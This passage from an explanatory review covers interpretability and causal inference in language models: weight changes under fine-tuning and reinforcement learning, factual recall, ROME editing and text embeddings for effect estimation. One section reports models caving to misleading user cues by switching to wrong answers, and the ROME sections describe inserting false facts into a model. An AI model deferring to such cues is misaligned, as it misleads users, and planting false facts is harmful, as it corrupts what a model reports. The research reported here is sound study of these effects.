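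Li and colleagues also ran an intervention, because even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the shared parts caused the loss. They froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task, and tested it on the second. In all nine combinations tested, the model performed between 2% and 84% better on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are relative, so a model whose score had fallen from 50 to 10 would only reach 18.4 after an 84% improvement.

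The experiment covered only Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and Li and colleagues report no control in which they froze an equal number of other components. Freezing any large part of a model limits how far training can change it, which might protect the second task whichever part was frozen. They also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task, and some of the protection could come from the models learning it less well.

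Li and colleagues studied small models, and the largest, Llama-2-7B, changed much less than the others during fine-tuning. They suggest that bigger models have more features to reuse. But Llama-2-7B was also trained for fewer passes through the data than Llama-3.2-1B on five of the six datasets, and it belongs to an older generation of models, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the smaller change.

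### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the main distinction between the two. However, many researchers also count methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO).

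The two kinds of training leave very different marks on the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage of training. They measured the share of weights that stayed the same:

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

Reinforcement learning (including DPO) left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all the layers.

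Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were almost identical to the originals and slightly more accurate on average. Which weights changed was also partly predictable. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

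Many of the weights counted as unchanged may have moved slightly during training, by amounts lost to rounding. The models store their weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, for example, the available values are about 0.00012 apart, so a much smaller change usually disappears. Rounding affects supervised fine-tuning as well, so the contrast between the two methods still shows that they change the weights by different amounts. But they may differ more in the size of the changes than in how many weights change.

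The contrast may also come more from the training data than from rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on the model's own best answers left most weights unchanged too. They suggest that a model needs to change less when it learns from text close to what it would have written. One of their own cases fits this explanation less well. A version of Mistral-7B kept 77% of its weights unchanged after learning preferences from fixed data, even though no earlier supervised stage had made those data familiar.

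Changing a few weights can change the mechanism a lot, because altered weights in an early component can change what every later component receives, as the weight-patching experiments showed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compared several pairs of models on maths problems and found that reinforcement learning made the activity along internal connections stronger and more varied. Stronger activity doesn't show that a connection matters more to the answer, for the same reason that a large change in a layer doesn't show that the layer matters more.

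Many developers use both methods, starting with supervised training. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) followed models through both stages and found that reinforcement learning mainly restored ability on unfamiliar problems that supervised training had damaged, and added little new ability. The study also broke each weight matrix down into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The amount of stretching hardly changed in either stage, but the rotations changed both when the ability was lost and when it was recovered.

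These findings suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining, but counting weights can't establish this. Researchers need to compare the models' circuits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) does this and notes that earlier studies rarely compared circuits across training methods.

### Following one circuit through several stages of training

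In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (October 2026) traced how models cave to misleading cues at each stage of training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the wrong option with it. Many people blame caving on the training that turns a base model into an assistant, since human raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

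The researchers used four kinds of cue, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they reset eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue. This reversed 69–92% of the caving to these cues on questions held back for testing, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

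The heads appear to have existed before assistant training. When Gupta and colleagues copied some of these heads' weights from the base model into the assistant, the assistant gave in about as often as before, so those weights don't explain the difference between the two models. The copied heads still took input from the assistant's other layers, where the relevant changes may have been.

The prompt format also affected the comparison. Four of the six base models could hardly answer any questions in the chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Comparing models in that format made it look as if assistant training had increased caving in four models. When both versions were given plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four, and training significantly reduced caving in four of the six models overall.

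Fine-tuning can make the old heads active in a new setting. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without misleading cues. In the chat format, the resulting model caved to misleading cues at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, and resetting the eight heads reversed 54–73% of its caving. The comparison is a little uneven because, without a cue, the model fine-tuned on 200 examples answered only about half the questions correctly, while the other model answered 73% correctly.

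Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect. Gupta and colleagues compared models after DPO with the same models after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the final stage than after DPO.

To find out why, they swapped attention patterns between the two versions in six middle layers, leaving each version's weights unchanged. Giving the earlier version the later one's patterns closed 61–73% of the gap in how much a suggested answer raised the wrong option's probability. For example, if the increase was 0.20 before the final stage and 0.30 after it (invented figures), the swap would bring the earlier version's increase to about 0.26 or 0.27. The reverse swap, which removed the change from the later version, closed a similar share of the gap.

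One control weakened the claim that those six layers are special. In one of the two model families, random sets of layers closed as much of the gap as the six layers did when they included layer 17, which contains another important head. Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets for each family, leaving out that layer, and none closed more than 30% of the gap. The six layers are therefore not the only place where researchers can change the effect.

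This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change when and how strongly a model uses a mechanism it already had. It also shows that the three accounts can overlap, because the heads already existed, a small amount of training made them active in chats, and changes to attention in other layers altered their input. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest part when models wrote free-form answers.

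It is also unclear how far these findings apply to much larger models. Gupta and colleagues found no change from reinforcement learning in a 70-billion-parameter model, but its weights had changed 45 times less than those of the related 8-billion-parameter model, so the treatment was much weaker. Their attention swaps covered only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has about 671 billion parameters, and found that 86% of its weights were unchanged. However, they compared its weights without intervening on its activations.

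## What a model states as fact and what is true in the world

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, when a misleading cue changed a model's answer, the correct answer to the question stayed the same. Researchers therefore need different evidence to establish what a model outputs than to establish what is true. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" raises at least four questions.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
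|---|---|
| How probable is "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in"? | One run of the model |
| What in the training data made "Paris" so probable? | Models retrained on altered data, or a comparison adjusted for confounders |
| Which components retrieve "Paris"? | Interventions on activations or weights |
| Is the tower in Paris? | A map or a visit |

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70 and "France" 0.15. Both completions are true, so the gap reflects how people usually write about the Eiffel Tower. Now suppose a researcher patches in an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum, and the probability of "Rome" rises to 0.90. This is evidence that the activation affects the model's answer, but not of where the tower is. A similar patch would probably work in a model whose training texts had all put the tower in Lyon. Knowing what in the training data caused the answer doesn't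 show whether it is true either, because thousands of documents can repeat a popular myth.

### What in the training data causes an answer

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) examines why BERT and similar models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___" as they do. In the paper's example, the place that appears most often with Obama in the training data is Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu. A model that picked the place appearing most often with each person would get Obama's birthplace wrong, but it would be right about many other people.

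When a model completes a sentence such as "[person] was born in", its answer could have three causes. The model may have seen the exact sentence in training. It may choose the answer that appears most often with the words "was born in", whoever the sentence is about. Or it may choose the answer that appears most often in the same sentence as the person's name, whatever the sentence says.

Retraining the models on data with different counts would test this directly, but it costs too much. Elazar and colleagues instead drew a causal graph. In the graph, true facts influence which names appear together and which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the dataset, the dataset shapes the model, and the model and prompt together determine the prediction. The graph tells the researchers which variables to adjust for, using the backdoor formula from the example of pictures and shares. For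 the link between subject and answer, the formula is

P(A = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σ꜀ P(A = 1 | T = t, C = c) · P(C = c)

T is 1 if a candidate answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, and A is 1 if the model gives that answer. C is the number of sentences that mention both the subject and the candidate, grouped into five ranges. The comparison is the subject's next most frequent candidate, with the same wording.

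| Prompt | Most frequent candidate (sentences) | Next candidate (sentences) | Model's answer | Difference in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari is a product of ___ | Apple (269) | Google (256) | Apple | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Safari was sold to ___ | Apple (269) | Google (256) | Boeing | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of ___ | France (31,535) | Germany (3,042) | France | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The Safari prompts are in the 100 to 1,000 sentence range and average 0.5. The Paris prompt is in the range above 1,000 and gives 1. The effect in this tiny sample is therefore 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.67. The last two prompts come from a set of 194 wordings that call for the same type of answer as the original wording, but usually a different answer. If a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", the word "not" apparently did not affect its answer.

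The study covered 32 models. The table gives the estimated effects for some of them, in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence in the data | Most frequent with the wording | Most frequent with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 versions of BERT-base with different seeds (mean) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
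| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

Elazar and colleagues take the first figure in the last column to mean that BERT-base bases 18.5% of its predictions on which candidate appears most often with the subject. The figure is an average difference, which equals that share only if being the most frequent candidate never makes an answer less likely. The averages also hide large differences between types of fact. Across the 25 versions of BERT-base, the effect in the last column was 57.6 points for capitals and almost zero for people's occupations.

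The researchers trained their own RoBERTa model, because the original's training data were not public, and tested it after each pass through the data. The effect of having the exact sentence in the training data stayed near zero for about 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.4 points. Accuracy on factual questions stayed around 22% throughout. Memorised sentences therefore influenced the model's answers more over time without making them noticeably more accurate.

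Two controls support the estimates. An imaginary model that always gave the correct answer would show effects of at most 1.6 points, so the method doesn't mistake correct answers for shortcuts. Networks with random weights mostly showed effects near zero, though in some the effect of wording reached about 3.6 points in either direction.

The estimates still depend on the assumption that no hidden confounder exists, which Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. A name's overall frequency could be one such confounder. "France" appears in more sentences than most country names, which makes it more likely to be the name that appears most often with a given subject. A trained model may also favour common words whatever the subject. The adjustment for the last column doesn't include overall frequency, and the random-weight control can't detect this problem because an untrained network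 hasn't learned which words are common.

The treatment is also somewhat vague. Researchers could stop Chicago from being the city that appears most often with Obama by deleting sentences about the two, or by adding sentences about Obama and Washington, and these changes might affect the model differently. To retrain the model, researchers would have to choose one, and randomising the change across training runs would deal with hidden confounders. In 2021, Wei and colleagues did something like this to study grammar, training several models while controlling how often particular words appeared. Elazar and colleagues suggest that similar experiments could validate their estimates for exact sentences. Until then, the figures are best read as rough estimates for an older kind of model, and they don't show how strongly a current chat assistant relies on the same shortcuts.

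### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the components that retrieve a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching that uses random noise to corrupt the input. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the landmark's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then measured how much of that answer's probability returned when they restored each internal state.

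Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

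In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored early states while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the effect depends on the MLPs above them. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention later copies these properties to the position where the model predicts the next word.

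They tested this by editing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory. A key k stands for the subject, and W turns it into a value Wk that carries the subject's properties. To give the subject a new value v, ROME changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer computes on ordinary text, and limits damage to other facts. For example, suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), and W has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). Both keys then give the value (1, 0), which we take to mean Paris. The edit should change the tower's value to (0, 1), meaning Rome.

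If we ignored other keys and set C to the identity matrix, the edit would change the tower's value to Rome, but it would also change the Louvre's value to (0.4, 0.6), more than halfway to Rome. If we calculate C from the two keys, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75). This is perpendicular to the Louvre's key, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so the edit changes the tower's value to Rome without changing the Louvre's. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so an edit can't avoid all interference with other keys.

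Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After an edit, the false answer was almost always more probable than the true one, and this held in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, at the last token of the subject's name. This matched the tracing results, which the researchers took as evidence of where and how the model stores facts.

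The edits also show that what a model states as fact can move far from what is true. After the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to treat the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit had generalised as intended, and in doing so produced a new falsehood. Edits can fail to carry over when the sentence is reversed. For example, changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

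### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to edit that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. ROME, which edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, changed the model's answers even for the many facts where tracing pointed to layers far from layer 6.

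They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90, for example, scores 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13, whereas it would be positive if tracing were a good guide. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

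These two percentages make the contrast look sharper than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain, and much of the apparent importance of the choice of layer may come from the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Over all the combinations, the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

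Tracing helped most when the edit closely resembled the tracing experiment, with the model trained to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even then it added only about 3 points.

The result doesn't contradict the match that Meng and colleagues found, because they compared averages over many facts. Middle layers can be good places to edit on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't reveal the best layer for editing it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added, so an edit could store a fact in many places other than where the model already stores it. The layers where tracing finds information about a fact during a run can therefore differ from the layers where an edit can change the output.

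Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthful behaviour. They studied Alpaca-7B, an assistant fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, starting from an earlier method that uses probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Adding a direction to those heads' outputs made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads seemed to have a special role in truthfulness.

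But the earlier method doesn't find the best edit for each set of heads. Wang and Veitch trained the edits to favour truthful answers over false ones, and restricted each edit to a given set of heads. Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but edits at random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five matched the whole-model result, and probes had not rated any of the five highly.

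The random heads had seemed unimportant because the original edits were poor. A comparison with random locations is therefore fair only if researchers optimise the edits there too. Even a successful edit at a single head did not show that truthfulness was located in that head. The result weakens evidence from trained edits more than evidence from patching, because training can create a new route to the desired output, whereas a patch uses a value that the model itself computed.

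Some later work does not use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at a software library's default layer. Hase and colleagues' results make this a reasonable choice, though tracing influenced the defaults. ROME's default layer for GPT-J, for example, came from tracing effects averaged over many facts.

An edit may be easier to locate than an original fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the mathematical form of ROME's changes to identify which layer somebody has edited. In the Eiffel Tower example, the edit adds (−1, 0.75) to the first row of W and (1, −0.75) to the second. Both are multiples of the same vector, and a ROME edit leaves this pattern in a matrix of any size. An investigator who found the pattern would know where somebody intervened, but not where the model had stored "Paris" before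 or whether the edit corrected an error or introduced one.

### Causal claims learned from text

Models also state causal facts, such as "temperature falls with altitude." A scientist could establish this from measurements and assumptions about how those measurements arose, or by carrying a thermometer up a mountain, but a language model can learn the sentence from an encyclopedia.

Under the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, associations alone can't in general settle questions about interventions. The theorem applies when the data come without causal assumptions. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* that people write their causal assumptions down, and that those statements are part of the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out correct causal answers from a model trained on text.

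*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument with a well-known correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person (r = 0.791). The figures alone don't show whether chocolate helps people win prizes or whether national wealth increases both chocolate consumption and the number of laureates. But someone may have written that wealth explains both. A model that learns to associate the question with that text can correctly answer, without analysing any figures, that giving people more chocolate would not produce more laureates.

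Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives a right causal answer only when the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. They call such models "causal parrots". A causal parrot would repeat false causal claims just as readily. They say they can't prove the conjecture, because that would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training data and showing that those facts were the answers that best reduced the error.

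Other researchers are more optimistic about what text can teach. Clinical trial reports describe what happened when doctors assigned a drug at random, so a model trained on them has learned from the results of interventions. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2023 that a learner trained only on records of an expert's experiments can learn a general strategy for experimenting, provided it can later intervene itself.

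Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same year. According to *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), a survey updated after its first release, these models beat existing algorithms at deciding which of two variables causes the other and answered 92% of counterfactual questions correctly, 20 points more than earlier methods. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that language models can infer causal direction from the names of the variables and the context, whereas traditional methods use measured values.

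The two sides agree that text contains causal information but disagree about whether a model can do more than repeat it. High scores on familiar questions can't settle this, and Zečević and colleagues raise that objection to the results on pairs of variables. A model could score well on the standard set of 108 pairs, which includes altitude and temperature, by remembering common knowledge. The set's creators also don't guarantee that every listed answer is right, so some answers marked correct might be false.

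Questions about invented things are more informative because their answers are unlikely to appear in training text. Zečević and colleagues asked models about chains of causes involving the made-up words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4's answers count against a strict version of the conjecture. They are weaker evidence that GPT-4 can discover causes, because each prompt supplied the links and the model only had to combine them.

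In another test, they compared models' answers with six small causal graphs. They describe GPT-4 as doing just as badly as GPT-3, and the two did get a similar number of links wrong. But GPT-3 mostly answered that no link existed, which produces few errors when the true graph has few links. On F1, which also penalises missing the true links, GPT-4 did better on all five graphs for which they scored it. On a graph about driving and fuel, for example, GPT-4 scored 0.64 and GPT-3 scored 0.11.

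Their most direct test of parroting used a lookup method. They computed embeddings of sentences stating 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, with each pair stated in the right order and in reverse. To decide whether one thing caused another, the method found the most similar stored sentence and copied its label. It did about as well overall as asking GPT-3 directly, so recall alone would be enough to reach GPT-3's scores. But the lookup also confused cause with effect, matching one sentence about driving style and fuel to the reversed claim that a lack of fuel causes driving.

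These tests are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models. An earlier version of the study was also online before GPT-4 was trained, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions. The researchers mention this possibility for other question sets, but not for the one with invented words.

If models repeat causal claims, they should do better on claims that were in their training data, which can be checked when that data is public. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested seven models on more than 18,000 sentences from medical papers. Half came from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and half dated from after 2024. The models, which were Pythia in three sizes, GPT-J-6B, two versions of Dolly and Qwen-7B, classified each sentence as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

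Accuracy was almost identical on the two halves. The models also spread their probabilities almost evenly over the four options, with an average entropy of 1.35, where pure guessing gives ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the problem is the lack of a structured representation of causes rather than too little exposure to causal sentences.

The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because models that are guessing will score the same on both halves even if exposure helps models that can do the task. The task also requires identifying what kind of claim a sentence makes, which a model could fail to do even if it had memorised the claim. All seven models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and most were already old in 2025. Repeating the comparison with a stronger model whose training data is also public would test the parrot hypothesis much better.

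## Embeddings as controls when estimating effects in the world

A language model can help with a causal question about the world even if it can't answer the question itself. In the example of pictures and shares, the editor can adjust for embeddings of the articles if nobody recorded their topics. The same problem occurs with images: the severity of a fracture affects both whether doctors operate and how well the patient recovers, but the only record of it may be an X-ray.

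### From an embedding to an estimate

1. Compute an embedding zᵢ of each article, using the text as it stood before anyone decided whether to add a picture.
2. Divide the articles at random into two halves.
3. On one half, train a model m(z) to predict the probability that an article has a picture, which statisticians call the propensity score. Train another model, g(t, z), to predict the number of shares with a picture (t = 1) and without one (t = 0).
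4. For each article in the other half, where Tᵢ is 1 if it had a picture and Yᵢ is its number of shares, compute

ψᵢ = g(1, zᵢ) − g(0, zᵢ) + Tᵢ(Yᵢ − g(1, zᵢ)) / m(zᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − g(0, zᵢ)) / (1 − m(zᵢ))

5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average ψᵢ over all the articles to estimate the ATE.

The first two terms of the formula are the effect the outcome model predicts. The other two correct this prediction using the model's errors on real articles and give more weight to articles whose treatment was unlikely. An illustrated politics article had a 20% chance of getting a picture, so the model's error on it is multiplied by five.

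The table shows the formula applied to the 200 articles from the original example, where the true effect is 2. An outcome model that omits topic predicts 10.8 shares for every article with a picture and 5.2 for every article without one. A treatment model that omits topic gives every article a 0.5 probability of having a picture.

| Outcome model | Treatment model | Predicted effect | Correction | Estimate |
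|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Ignores topic | Right | 5.6 | −3.6 | 2.0 |
| Right | Ignores topic | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Ignores topic | Ignores topic | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |

In the second row, illustrated sport articles get 1.2 more shares than predicted, and illustrated politics articles get 4.8 fewer. After weighting by 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, these errors average −1.8 over the 200 articles. The weighted errors for articles without pictures average +1.8, so the correction is −1.8 − 1.8 = −3.6. In the third row, the outcome model's errors average zero within each topic, so the wrong weights don't affect the estimate.

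The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. In practice both are usually a little wrong, but the error in the estimate depends on the product of their errors, so it is small when both are small. Suppose the outcome model predicts 11 shares instead of 12 for illustrated sport articles, and the treatment model gives sport articles a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.80. The predicted effect is then 1.5, but the corrected estimate is 2.03.

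The editor splits the sample because a flexible model can memorise the articles it was trained on. If it did, its errors on those articles would be close to zero, and so would the correction. The procedure, with machine-learning models in step 3, is a form of double machine learning.

*Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) gives the same formula but with a plus sign before the last term. The plus sign is presumably a misprint, since it would leave the estimate in the second row at 5.6. The paper's experiments used a different formula.

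The editor may also want to know which articles benefit most from a picture. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) describes training another model to predict ψᵢ from the embedding, which gives an estimated CATE for each text. This estimate is also doubly robust, but the method's outcome and treatment models use recorded confounders, and only the last model uses the embedding.

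### What the embedding has to keep

The estimate is right only if the text contains everything that confounds the comparison and the embedding preserves it. For example, an editor might illustrate a story because a good photographer was there, and the photographer's presence might also have improved the reporting. If the text doesn't reveal that the photographer was there, no embedding of it will help. An embedding can also lose information that the text contains. Schulte and colleagues cut film reviews to their first 128 tokens, so their embeddings couldn't reflect anything that came later.

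An embedding can control for confounding without preserving the whole text. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) proves that if adjusting for the full text is enough to remove confounding, then it is also enough to adjust for an embedding that keeps either everything in the text that predicts the treatment or everything that predicts the outcome. The embedding can even drop information that predicts only one of the two, since a confounder has to influence both.

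The theorem requires the embedding to keep all the relevant information, but an embedding can predict treatment and outcome well without doing so. In the earlier example where pictures had no effect, editors tended to illustrate major stories. If the embedding captures the topic perfectly but not whether a story is major, the adjusted estimate is 2, while the true effect is 0. Topic and picture together still explain 73% of the variation in shares in that example, which most researchers would consider a good fit.

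Very accurate prediction of the treatment can even be a bad sign. If the article's text includes picture captions, the embedding will show which articles have pictures, and m(z) will be close to 0 or 1. Positivity then fails, because the editor has no comparable articles without pictures. (This is a bigger problem when the text itself is the treatment.)

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check these assumptions from the data. They suggest using the best language model available, reasoning that what matters for understanding a text probably also matters to the people who react to it. This advice is reasonable, but it relies on good prediction, so it has the weakness just described.

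They also simulated a confounder that could only partly be inferred from the text. Their adjustment got worse as the hidden part grew, but it was better than no adjustment at every level they tested. In other settings, partial adjustment can make an estimate worse. If one confounder raises the estimate by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the unadjusted estimate is correct, and adjusting for only one of them biases it.

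### Frozen and fine-tuned embeddings

The simplest approach is to take an embedding from a pretrained model and leave the model's weights frozen. Veitch and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT so that its embeddings would keep what matters for the adjustment. Their method, Causal BERT, adds small networks that predict the treatment and the outcome from the embedding λ, and trains everything together to minimise

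L = (y − g(t, λ))² + CrossEntropy(t, m(λ)) + L_words

The first two terms are the errors in predicting the outcome and the treatment. The third is BERT's usual error in filling in hidden words, which keeps the embedding tied to the language of the text. The effect estimate is then an average of the outcome model's predictions on held-out texts, either unweighted or weighted by the treatment probability. Neither version includes the correction terms that make an estimate doubly robust.

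They tested this on about 90,000 comments from three Reddit forums. The treatment was a label showing the author's gender. They simulated the comments' scores so that the label had a true direct effect of 1.00 and the forum also affected the score. With moderate confounding, the estimated effect was 1.24 from the raw comparison, 1.07 from Causal BERT, and −15.0 from frozen BERT embeddings.

Missing information about the forum can't explain an estimate as far off as −15.0. Using a simple count of the words in each comment gave an estimate of 1.17. Veitch and colleagues made the frozen embeddings by summing the token vectors, so longer comments got larger embeddings, which may have made the fitted models unstable. The result shows that careless use of a frozen embedding can badly distort an estimate, but it isn't a fair measure of what fine-tuning adds.

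The other dataset had 11,778 computer science papers and a true effect of 0.06 on the probability of acceptance. The raw comparison gave 0.14, and Causal BERT gave 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the estimator. An ordinary topic model, which had no information about treatment or outcome, gave the same two estimates. Fine-tuning without the hidden-word task gave 0.19 and 0.18, both further from the true effect than the raw comparison.

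The table shows the Reddit results as Veitch and colleagues varied the confounding and the random noise in the scores. The true effect is always 1.00.

| Confounding | Noise | Raw comparison | Causal BERT, direct | Causal BERT, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Medium | Low | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| High | Low | 3.48 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| Low | High | 0.99 | 1.50 | 2.07 |
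| Medium | High | 1.22 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| High | High | 3.51 | 1.12 | 1.27 |

Fine-tuning helps a lot when confounding is strong. When there is little confounding and a lot of noise, it can turn an almost perfect estimate into one that is twice the true effect, probably because a large network trained on noisy outcomes learns some of the noise. Researchers with real data don't know which of these situations they are in, so they should also report the raw comparison and an estimate from a simpler text representation. Fine-tuning also has to be repeated for every new outcome, whereas a frozen embedding can be reused.

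In the real acceptance decisions, including a theorem appeared to raise a paper's chance of acceptance by 21 percentage points before adjustment and by 16 or 18 points after. The drop is plausible, since technical subjects call for more theorems and may have different acceptance rates, but nobody knows the true effect.

### Rotation, sparsity and intrinsic dimension

An embedding often has more than 700 numbers, and a study may have only a thousand texts. Statisticians usually deal with this by assuming that the function they want to estimate is simple, for example sparse (only a few of the numbers matter) or additive (each number contributes separately). Schulte and colleagues argue that neither assumption is justified for embeddings.

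The reason is similar to the remixing problem with sparse autoencoders. The network's next layer can undo any rotation of the embedding, so pretraining gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

For example, suppose the expected number of shares is 2z₁, which depends only on the first of two coordinates. After a rotation by 45°, the coordinates are u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and the same function is √2u₁ + √2u₂, which is no longer sparse because it depends on both coordinates. Additivity also fails, because z₁² becomes (u₁ + u₂)²/2, which contains the product u₁u₂.

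This affects the choice of model in step 3. Lasso regression selects a few important coordinates, and random forests split the data on one coordinate at a time, so both depend on the axes, unlike ordinary linear regression. The argument doesn't rule out sparsity in a particular network, whose axes might happen to be useful, but researchers shouldn't rely on it.

Rotation preserves two other properties: smoothness, meaning that similar embeddings lead to similar predictions, and low intrinsic dimension. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, Schulte and colleagues estimated that 1,024-number embeddings of chest X-rays lie close to a surface of about 12 dimensions.

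This matters because the error in estimating a function with s continuous derivatives from n examples typically shrinks like

n^(−s/(2s + d))

where d is the dimension. With s = 2 and d = 1,024, halving the error takes 2⁵¹⁴ times as much data, which is impossible. With d = 12, it takes 256 times as much.

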